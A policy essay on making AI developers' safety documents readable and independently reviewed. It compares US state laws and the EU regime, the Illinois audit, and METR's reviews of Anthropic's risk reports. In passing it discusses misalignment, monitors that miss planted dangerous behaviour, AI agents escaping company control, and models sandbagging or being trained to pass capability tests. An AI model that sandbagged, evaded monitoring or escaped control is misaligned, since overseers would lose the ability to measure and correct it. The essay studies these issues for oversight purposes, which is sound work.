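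The EU's AI Act (2024) relies more on developers submitting documents to officials. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time they release a model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They must publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

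| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the document be readable? | No. The developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" it | No. The developer must publish it | No. Same wording as California, but risk summaries must be machine-readable | No |
| Are false or misleading statements banned? | Yes, if material, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception | The Commission can fine a developer for misleading answers to its requests |
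| Must an outsider review it? | No, but the developer must disclose any outside evaluators' part | No | Yes, from 2028. An auditor tests compliance with the publication and framework duties | Under the code, outside evaluators usually test the model, not the document |
| What may the developer redact? | What it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Same grounds | Same grounds | Published summaries can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; the AI Office sees the full text |

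In all three states, a developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. California and Illinois also require the developer to keep the unredacted version for five years.

None of these laws has an equivalent of the plain English rule. "Clearly and conspicuously" most naturally describes where and how a company posts the document, so a company could probably comply by posting a prominent link to 300 impenetrable pages. Illinois asks for a "short and plain statement" of each critical safety incident, but developers send those reports to officials, and the state exempts them from its freedom of information law. Machine-readable summaries may help outsiders use software to compare developers, but only if developers report comparable facts.

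The ban on misleading statements has more force. Suppose a developer writes, "We monitor our employees' use of our models for dangerous behaviour." The sentence is true, but the company's tests show that the monitor misses half of the dangerous behaviour planted by testers. A court might well call the sentence misleading. The developer would reply that it wrote the sentence in good faith, a defence that a company selling shares doesn't have against Section 11 of the Securities Act. Nobody will bring a case unless they learn about the test results, which are in the company's files.

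### The Illinois audit

New York's legislators considered requiring developers to hire an outside auditor, but the final law left this out (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois's law as the only AI law in the United States that requires developers to hire an outside auditor.

From 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large, a developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor writes a signed report covering:

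- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed

The audit criteria come from Section 10, which requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, publish transparency reports, and send officials summaries of internal risks. Section 10 also bans misleading statements and limits redaction. On a natural reading, an auditor who finds the poor test results for the monitor has to ask whether the company's sentence about monitoring was misleading. This goes further than an auditor's duty to read an annual report, because the AI auditor is hired to check compliance and can ask for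 the evidence. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which comes under a different section.

An auditor's ability to judge compliance still depends largely on what the developer chose to promise. The auditor can check "we test every model for knowledge of biological weapons before release" by comparing the dates of the tests and the releases, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the company complied with "we apply appropriate safeguards". The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, but the developer decides what to commit to on each. It therefore sets some of the criteria for its own audit, like the Dutch companies whose sustainability information was checked only against their own criteria.

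A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in another document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI developer Anthropic. Calvin said the company was the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy, and that the framework contained nothing binding about using models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's official framework under the Illinois law, the auditor won't test whether the company kept the promises in its safety policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

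The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but Section 10 doesn't require a licence. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. A firm might not be allowed to audit a framework it advised on, because its fee for the advice could count as a financial interest. The Act's definitions don't cover that term.

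Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the rules for auditing financial accounts, which don't cover how to test an AI company's safeguards. The Act also doesn't set a level of assurance. "Substantially complied" sounds like the positive opinion of a reasonable assurance report, but one auditor could reach it after inspecting hundreds of records and another after a few interviews. Readers will have to check the section on method to see how much work the auditor did.

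The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for information that would help someone steal a model, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to support its conclusion if anyone questions it later.

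The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The regulator might not see much more than the public does, because the Act gives officials access to the report "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests. Legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, though the Act doesn't clearly give them the right to it.

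The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk to requiring them to show that the process works. That is a fair description of the auditor's task. But a developer could follow its process faithfully and still be wrong about how dangerous its model is, and checking that judgement requires a different kind of review.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

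In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long, partly redacted *Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The contents list shows that Anthropic bases its argument there on eight claims. Three of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment the company hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

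METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its assessment of that section on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included passages the public did not see, and lacked the wider access to company information that Anthropic later offered evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. After hearing from Anthropic, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept its conclusions.

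Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

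A reader who saw only the headline would learn that an outsider agreed with the company. The outsider's reason, that this year's model is limited, matters more because it gets weaker as models improve. Good safeguards might also protect people from next year's model.

The withheld passages also changed METR's view, because they contained examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove these examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But removing them left the public with too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Even if each redaction is justified, together they can bias the document, and only someone who has read both versions can tell whether they have.

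California's rules on redaction apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so they may not cover a risk report that goes beyond the legal minimum. The ban on misleading statements would still apply. If redactions made a section look too favorable, the developer could correct that impression without giving details by adding a sentence such as "The examples we have removed show our monitoring in a worse light than the rest of this section."

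### How the review differs from an assurance engagement

| | METR's October review | Assurance under ISSA 5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's internal report only | Whatever records are needed to support a conclusion |
| Criteria | METR's judgement of whether the evidence and reasoning supported the claim | Suitable criteria, settled in advance and available to readers |
| Independence | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and METR disclosed this | The provider must meet an ethics code with independence rules, though the company usually pays |
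| Conclusion | A best guess about the risk, with criticism of the argument for it | A positive opinion or a statement that nothing came to light, modified if there is a material problem |

METR's access was closer to that of an auditor reading an annual report than to that of an assurance provider. It could notice weak arguments and inconsistent passages, but it could not trace a figure on monitoring back to Anthropic's records, so it would have missed an error like the chemical company's missing gas bill.

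The lack of fixed criteria also has a drawback, because another group of AI researchers might read the same risk report and disagree with METR. But fixed criteria might have served readers worse. If Anthropic had written them, an assurance provider could have confirmed that Anthropic ran every evaluation it had planned, without asking whether those evaluations could detect a dangerous model.

METR's free-form conclusion was an advantage because it let METR tell readers that the company was probably right, but that the company's report didn't prove it. With a modified assurance conclusion, METR could have warned readers about the evidence but couldn't have told them anything about the likely risk.

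METR's independence is the most disputed point. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Gyges was responding to Amodei, who had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The objection to that comparison is sound, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

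The October review is some evidence that METR doesn't just approve what it reads, since it severely criticized the report and Anthropic allowed its publication. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had a veto and readers can't know whether other reviews went unpublished. Anthropic has since given up that veto for at least some work. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

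### Other published reviews

METR also wrote the other main reviews of Anthropic's risk documents. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR its drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge what the redactions would keep from the public.

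When reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR (2026) used its own tests as well as the company's evidence. It had measured how long a software task the model could complete, so the reviewers could compare the report with outside evidence, much as an auditor compares a chief executive's letter with the audited accounts.

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published its original review together with an updated one and an account of the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR had objected to, which they can't when an auditor gets a company to correct its annual report before publication.

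For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a developer's document. The report came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies might escape the companies' control. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An outsider's own report can cover several companies on the same terms and raise topics that a company would leave out, but readers can't learn from it which sentences in the company's report to distrust.

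The deepest access came in the autumn, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR was not paid, but it could use Anthropic's models for free for the work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

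METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had seen little for its October review, from which Anthropic redacted nothing. It saw far more in November, but readers could check much less of its reasoning. More access makes the reviewer's judgement better informed, but the public has to take more of it on trust.

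The same work produced a second review of the August risk report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of that section gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more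 informative than "less than two".

Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters, and 1.97 is within 2 percent of that threshold, so a small error could put it on the other side, just as a small accounting error can turn a loss into a profit. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. The public could not find this out until someone read the private version.

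## Designing a requirement for readable, externally reviewed AI safety documents

Suppose an AI developer writes in the system card for a new model, "Testing found no dangerous biological capability." The company had planned five tests with 80 questions in total, and had decided that a score below 20 percent would rule out the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff ran three of the tests before the release date, and the model correctly answered 7 of the 50 questions in those tests, or 14 percent.

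The company compared a score on three tests with a threshold it set for five. If the model got 9 of the other 30 questions right, its total would be 16 out of 80, or 20 percent. The system card doesn't give readers enough information to work this out. To prevent this kind of sentence, an official drafting a law or a developer drafting its own policy has to make several choices about readers, reviewers and consequences.

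### The reader and the plain section

Specialists need pages of technical detail to judge whether a model's safety tests were any good. Officials and business customers need the conclusion and its weak points to decide whether to allow or buy the model. The public has the most to lose if the model is dangerous, though few people will read a system card unprompted. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that US lawmakers have mostly designed independent review around developers and catastrophic risks. Organizations that use AI also need evidence about how it performs in their own work.

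The drafter can name one reader for the front of the document, such as a state emergency planner with no training in AI, and another for the rest, such as an expert in testing models. The SEC wrote the plain English rule for ordinary investors, but researchers mostly measured its effects through prices that professionals set. A regulator that names its reader precisely can recruit people who fit the description and test whether they understand the document.

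The alternative is to require plain language throughout the document, which would stop a developer from putting awkward facts in the part that is hard to read. But specialists need terms and tables that would take pages to explain, and the SEC applied its strictest plain-language principles only to certain sections of a prospectus.

Some evidence supports a short front section. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, gave 235 people either a short, plain card about a proposed AI system or a full impact report, and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public all worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. The researchers had designed the card themselves, and it described particular uses of AI, so the result may not apply to a system card for a general-purpose model.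 They also cite an earlier experiment in which a shorter card was easier to understand but slightly reduced trust in the AI, which may be the right response to a safety document.

A fixed list of questions for the front section is better than a page limit, which would leave the developer to decide what to cut. The list would also help readers compare models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names across the model documents it examined. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. The largest gaps were in safety-critical topics. The paper proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields that every developer of a high-impact model would complete.

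Under a heading such as "What we tested and what we did not", the developer could write:

> We have not finished testing whether this model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. We planned five tests and ran three before release. The model answered 7 of 50 questions correctly. We ran out of time for the other two, which test practical laboratory advice and have 30 questions. If the model answers 9 or more of those correctly, our tests will not rule out the danger.

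The rewrite uses "7 of 50" instead of "14 percent" because people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%", according to research that Bogucka and colleagues cite.

### Testing whether the reader understands

A regulator could assess readability with a formula, an official's judgement or a test on real readers. Formulas are cheap, but they would give the original sentence a good score because it is only six words long. Officials can ask for specific changes, though the improvement in prospectuses faded within a few years of the SEC's rule. Reader tests cost the most, but they come closest to measuring whether readers understand the document.

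For this claim, the regulator could use the method for testing medicine leaflets and ask 20 emergency planners whether the company ran every test it planned and what result would change its conclusion. Nobody could answer either question from the original sentence. The regulator or reviewer should write the questions after seeing the test plan.

Developers release models too often to repeat the full test each time. They could test the standard layout once. For each release, they could then test only the new passages about severe risks and use a language model to check the rest of the document for missing answers.

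### Which claims to review, and against what criteria

Reviewing every sentence would be expensive, and letting the developer choose what to review would encourage it to pick flattering figures, as some Dutch companies may have done when they bought assurance only on selected figures. A reasonable compromise is to review the front section and every claim the company relied on when it decided to release the model. The biological claim would belong to both categories.

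The reviewer then needs criteria, and one option is the developer's own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The main reason it gives is that customers, governments and even a company's own directors often can't tell whether the company does. It also cites research showing that employees improve their work when they expect an audit.

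As with the Illinois audit, the result of the review depends on what the developer promised. Running three of the planned tests satisfies a commitment to "test each model for biological risk before release", but not a commitment to run every planned test. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording, such as saying a company "may" consult outside experts, with a commitment to consult them under stated conditions. A company can also turn each promise into yes-or-no checks. These checks make the review more consistent, but they cost more to set up and can make the framework harder to change when new risks appear.

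Another option is a reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, because developers often leave out basic details of their methods, so readers can't judge the results or repeat the tests. A report can earn a point, half a point or nothing on each of STREAM's 28 criteria. The criteria cover the threat, the design and grading of the test, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, the model's scores, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and how the company interpreted the results.

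Several of these criteria would expose weaknesses in the biological claim. The developer would have to state what score would "rule out" the capability, and whether it set that threshold before or after the test. It would also have to give the number of questions and the statistical uncertainty. If the 50 questions were a random sample of those the company could have asked, a score of 7 correct, or 14 percent, would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 26 percent for the true score. With the same percentage correct on 400 questions, the interval would be about 11 to 18 percent. Only the larger test gives much reason to believe that the true score is below 20 percent.

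The STREAM checklist has no item for tests that a company planned but never ran. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer, because it includes a question about how developers address the risk of selective reporting and unreported evaluations. A drafter should go further and require a list of every planned test, with a reason for each one the company dropped.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that their standard measures the quality of reporting, so a company could meet it while describing a badly flawed test. Someone still has to judge whether the tests could have detected a dangerous model. A low score on a biology test might mean that the model knows little biology, or that the testers asked the wrong questions. When a company argues from such tests that its system lacks the ability to cause harm, researchers call this an "inability" argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*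 (2025) points out that even well-supported safety arguments usually leave some doubt.

A law could require the reviewer to check reporting and compliance against fixed criteria, and to give a separate opinion on whether the tests were adequate. Separating the two would show readers which conclusions another reviewer would probably reach and which depend more on this reviewer's judgement. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was an opinion on adequacy.

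### How much checking to require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers know how much work went into an audit and what it could have missed. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, plus a little internal information | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
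| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff from several teams | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

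Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might correctly report that the public version of a model refuses dangerous requests, while employees use a more capable version without those safeguards, so there is good reason to ask which other versions exist. Examining the whole company would make each audit slower and more expensive, so a first law might apply the wider scope only to the largest developers.

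Many of the proposal's contributors have an interest in its success. Several work for organizations that could carry out the audits or provide related services. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include an AI insurance business and employees of leading AI companies. A regulator can still consider the levels, but it should get its own estimates of their cost and benefits.

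### The biological claim under three kinds of check

The least demanding option is a consistency check, modelled on an auditor's duty to read the annual report. The reviewer compares the sentence in the system card with the company's test plan and summary of results, and finds that the plan lists five tests but the summary only three. The reviewer asks the company to correct the card, and the company publishes the plain version above. If the company refused, the reviewer would publicly describe the inconsistency. The check takes perhaps a day and catches the most obvious problem, if the law gives the reviewer the right to see the plan.

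A reviewer giving limited assurance does somewhat more. They ask the testing team how it scored the answers and trace the 7 correct ones to the test log. Everything matches, so they write:

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's account of its biological tests is materially misstated. We interviewed staff and compared the scores with the test log. We did not read the model's answers or repeat any test.

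For reasonable assurance, the reviewer reads the answers and discovers that the model refused to respond to 20 of the 50 questions because its safeguards were on. The company counted the refusals as wrong answers. Someone who found a way around the safeguards might do better, so the reviewer obtains a version of the model that doesn't refuse and runs all five tests. It answers 12 of the original 50 questions correctly and 10 of the other 30. That makes 22 out of 80, or 27.5 percent. If the company won't change its account, the reviewer writes:

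> In our opinion, the company's account of its biological tests is materially misstated. The company counted 20 refusals as wrong answers. Without refusals, the model answered 22 of 80 questions correctly in the five planned tests. This is above the company's threshold, so the tests do not rule out a dangerous capability.

The new score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, since a test that can rule out a capability may still be easy enough for a model without that capability to pass. The company has to test further or treat the model as if it had the capability.

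If the company instead corrects its system card, the reviewer can give a clean opinion because the card is now accurate, even though the result it reports is worrying. The law should therefore prevent developers from advertising a clean opinion as proof that a model is safe.

Drafters could vary the level of assurance within a document. They could require a consistency check of the whole document, limited assurance on most claims about severe risks, and reasonable assurance on any claim that a dangerous capability is absent. The last kind of claim needs more assurance because a developer that wrongly concludes a capability is absent could see no reason for safeguards.

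### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay the reviewer, as Illinois will require from 2028. The developer can find someone qualified quickly and is more likely to cooperate. But the reviewer will want to be hired again, which is how managerial capture arises in sustainability assurance. Kalkar and colleagues give a more alarming example from before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get the top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency could go to another.

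Under this proposal, companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the reviewer. A separate body would decide who is qualified. One of the proposal's precedents is the fee that US public companies pay to support the PCAOB, which oversees their auditors. The precedent is only partial, because companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

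Britain's financial regulator uses an arrangement between these two. It can order a firm to have a review by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could adopt this model sooner than it could set up a fund. It would keep a list of approved reviewers, assign one to each developer and fix the rates. The developer would still pay, but couldn't replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one.

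California has taken a step towards such a list. SB 813, which it passed in September 2026, lets a state agency approve verification organizations, but developers don't have to use them.

Whoever appoints the reviewers, the law should keep their fee independent of the result and bar them from selling advice to the developers they review. Brundage and colleagues would also prohibit lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and want a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. They consider these safeguards insufficient while the company chooses its own auditor, and call for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

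### How to handle secret material

Some details of a biological test could help an attacker, and others could help a competitor. If the developer deletes them from the public version, readers can't tell whether it also deleted anything unfavourable. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them.

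In this example, the questions and the names of any pathogens should stay secret. The number of tests, the threshold and the score wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, so the developer should publish them. The law could also require the reviewer to state whether the deletions make the remaining text look too favourable, which was a problem with Anthropic's risk report.

The reviewer needs to see the secret material without creating a new way to steal it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies planning a merger already let small teams read each other's secrets in isolated "clean rooms", and Brundage and colleagues recommend similar facilities for AI audits. These rooms would also prevent the developer from watching the auditor's tests and training its next model to pass them.

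The developer and the reviewer will sometimes disagree about access. Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer propose an alternative source of evidence, as large online platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act, and would have an arbitrator decide. If the reviewer still couldn't see enough, "insufficient evidence" would be a valid public finding. Without this rule, a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding the log that shows the 20 refusals.

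### What the reviewer publishes

Homewood and colleagues list four options for disclosing a review: publish nothing, announce that the review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with planned improvements. Keeping the review private may encourage employees to speak more openly, but outsiders then learn nothing from it, and they learn very little from an announcement. Even a published conclusion can be uninformative if it is nearly always the same. Australian auditors, for example, modified only 3 of 8,940 conclusions on annual reports.

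Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and publishing a short statement of the review's scope, result and limits. Brundage and colleagues would let the company write the public summary if the auditor confirms that it is fair. Having the reviewer write it would be safer, because a company can emphasize what flatters it without making the summary unfair enough for the auditor to reject.

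The reviewer should also publish any important corrections the company made. For the biological claim, the statement could include: "The company's draft said that testing found no dangerous capability. We found that the company had run only three of five planned tests, and it changed the text." Unlike the private corrections that auditors obtain in annual reports, published ones would show readers what the review achieved and how candid the first draft was. Companies might argue longer over each change to avoid having it published, so the reviewer should leave out minor edits.

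### What follows a failure

A regulator could block a model's release until the developer fixes its documents, much as the SEC can hold up a sale of securities. Homewood and colleagues describe milder options for a company that fails a compliance review. It could carry on as planned, or delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas it named in advance. Delay gives the company a strong reason to fix problems, but it also encourages superficial fixes.

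The consequences should depend on what went wrong:

- If readers can't understand a passage, the developer rewrites it and tests it again. Release doesn't have to wait unless the passage concerns a severe risk.
- If a claim is misleading, the developer corrects it before release, or immediately if the model is already public.
- If the developer skipped a test that its framework requires, it finishes the test before release.
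- If the model scores above the threshold, the developer applies whatever safeguards its framework prescribes for that result.

The regulator should not fine a developer merely for reporting a high score, because that would discourage careful testing. It should save fines for concealment and for repeated failures to make corrections. Kalkar and colleagues would also give the company a chance to respond. The reviewer would then test the correction and check that it hadn't caused new problems. A panel of reviewers who had no part in the original work would settle technical disputes.

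### Where the comparison with companies fails

Double-entry bookkeeping helps financial auditors. A company records a sale both as revenue and as cash or money owed, and the bank and the customer keep their own records. An AI test may leave only one log, on the developer's computers. If someone deletes a bad result from it, no other record, inside or outside the company, would show the deletion. The best substitute is for the developer to give an outsider its test plan before testing begins. Brundage and colleagues also suggest tracking the use of computing power, which could reveal large undisclosed training runs but is technically hard to do well. Even good tracking would probably miss a short biological test, because it uses so little computing power.

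Reviewers of AI safety documents can often give the same model the same questions again, an advantage over financial auditors, who can't repeat last year's sales to check reported revenue. The law should therefore require developers to keep the tested version of the model for a fixed period, along with its settings and answers.

The criteria are also much less mature than accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet developed universally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The developer in the example chose its own 20 percent threshold, and experts might reasonably prefer 10 or 30. Kalkar and colleagues would have reviewers disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, which is more honest than setting a precise pass mark nobody can justify. They would add requirements as methods improve.

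Annual accounts describe a year that has ended, whereas a developer can change a model or its safeguards any week. A reviewer who tested the model on Monday can't vouch for a version with web search that the company releases on Friday. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases as they happen, and monitoring frequent changes automatically. An audit conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends system cards that record updates and repaired hazards across releases. The simplest rule would have the reviewer name the exact model and list the changes that would cancel the conclusion.

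There are few qualified reviewers, and many have worked with the people they would review. Kalkar and colleagues worry that reviewers and developers also think alike about AI risks, so a reviewer might overlook the same problems as the developer. Large accounting firms are more distant from developers and know how to test compliance, but Homewood and colleagues rate their AI expertise as low. They rate specialist evaluation firms as strong in AI expertise but weaker in compliance testing, and suggest pairing the two kinds of firm. An accountant might notice that two tests were missing, and an evaluator would know to ask about refusals. If the law requires more reviews than competent people can carry out, reviews will be superficial, so the requirement could start with the largest developers and expand as the number of reviewers grows.

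Finally, an investor who dislikes a company's risks can sell the shares or spread the money across other companies. A person living near the victim of a biological attack cannot avoid the risk in these ways, and may never have used the model. The legal test of whether a fact would matter to a "reasonable investor" is therefore wrong for AI safety documents. Two missing biological tests might not affect a large company's share price. A law could instead define a fact as material if it could change the judgement of someone the model might harm, or of an official responsible for protecting them.

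The choice of risks to include also depends on who might be harmed. Kalkar and colleagues object to the focus on catastrophes because people more often encounter problems such as unfair screening of job applicants. Their criticism is fair, but the same document can't easily cover both kinds of risk. Catastrophic risks depend heavily on the model, so the developer is the natural author of a document about them. The risks of a hiring system also depend on how an employer uses it, and the employer would have to supply much of the evidence.

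### Objections to plain and reviewed documents

The biological example shows that plain language can be precise, though some developers will argue otherwise. The plain version contains the number of tests, the score and the result that would change the conclusion. But it simplifies the threat. One company might use "someone without scientific training" to mean a person with no degree, while another might include undergraduates. The developer can give the exact definition in the technical section and refer to it from the front. The law should also make clear that a qualification on page 90 does not excuse a front section that would mislead most readers.

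A more serious objection is that reviewed documents create false confidence. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken finding of compliance could do this. Critics also warn of "safetywashing", in which companies look safer by publishing information or meeting formal measures that do little to improve safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) responds that disclosure rules should aim at safety outcomes, not just require lists of measures. That would help with the developer's document, but readers could still misunderstand the review, as many investors misunderstand what auditors check.

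The regulator should therefore test the reviewer's statement on readers too. If, after several rewrites, many readers still take the limited conclusion above to mean that the model is safe, the regulator should require a more thorough review or drop the published conclusion. If most people mistake a light review for a thorough one, they could end up worse informed than if there had been no review.

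Developers will also write to pass whatever test the requirement sets. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to meet a target optimize for it instead of its purpose. A readability formula would lead developers to write short, empty sentences. Writing to pass a reader test does little harm as long as someone other than the developer picks the facts that readers have to find, because the easiest way to pass is to include those facts.

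Training a model to the capability test is more dangerous, because reviewers could then learn nothing about the danger from a low score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests in a similar way. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers can keep some questions secret, replace them regularly and add hidden markers that would later show whether a developer had trained on the questions. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just repeating the company's.

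The last objection is that developers needn't write plainly because language models can now summarize any text. The developer should still be responsible for one official summary in its own words. A model's summary won't reveal two missing tests if the system card doesn't mention them. Readers might also get different summaries of the same report, or ask a developer's chatbot to summarize its own risks.

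Still, language models make it less important for the whole document to be plain and more important for it to include a complete technical section in a standard format. *Blueprints of Trust* notes that most system cards are PDFs or web pages, and that very few are structured so that software can use them directly. If every developer listed its planned tests, completed tests, thresholds and scores in the same fields, a simple program could flag the biological claim as soon as the company published it.
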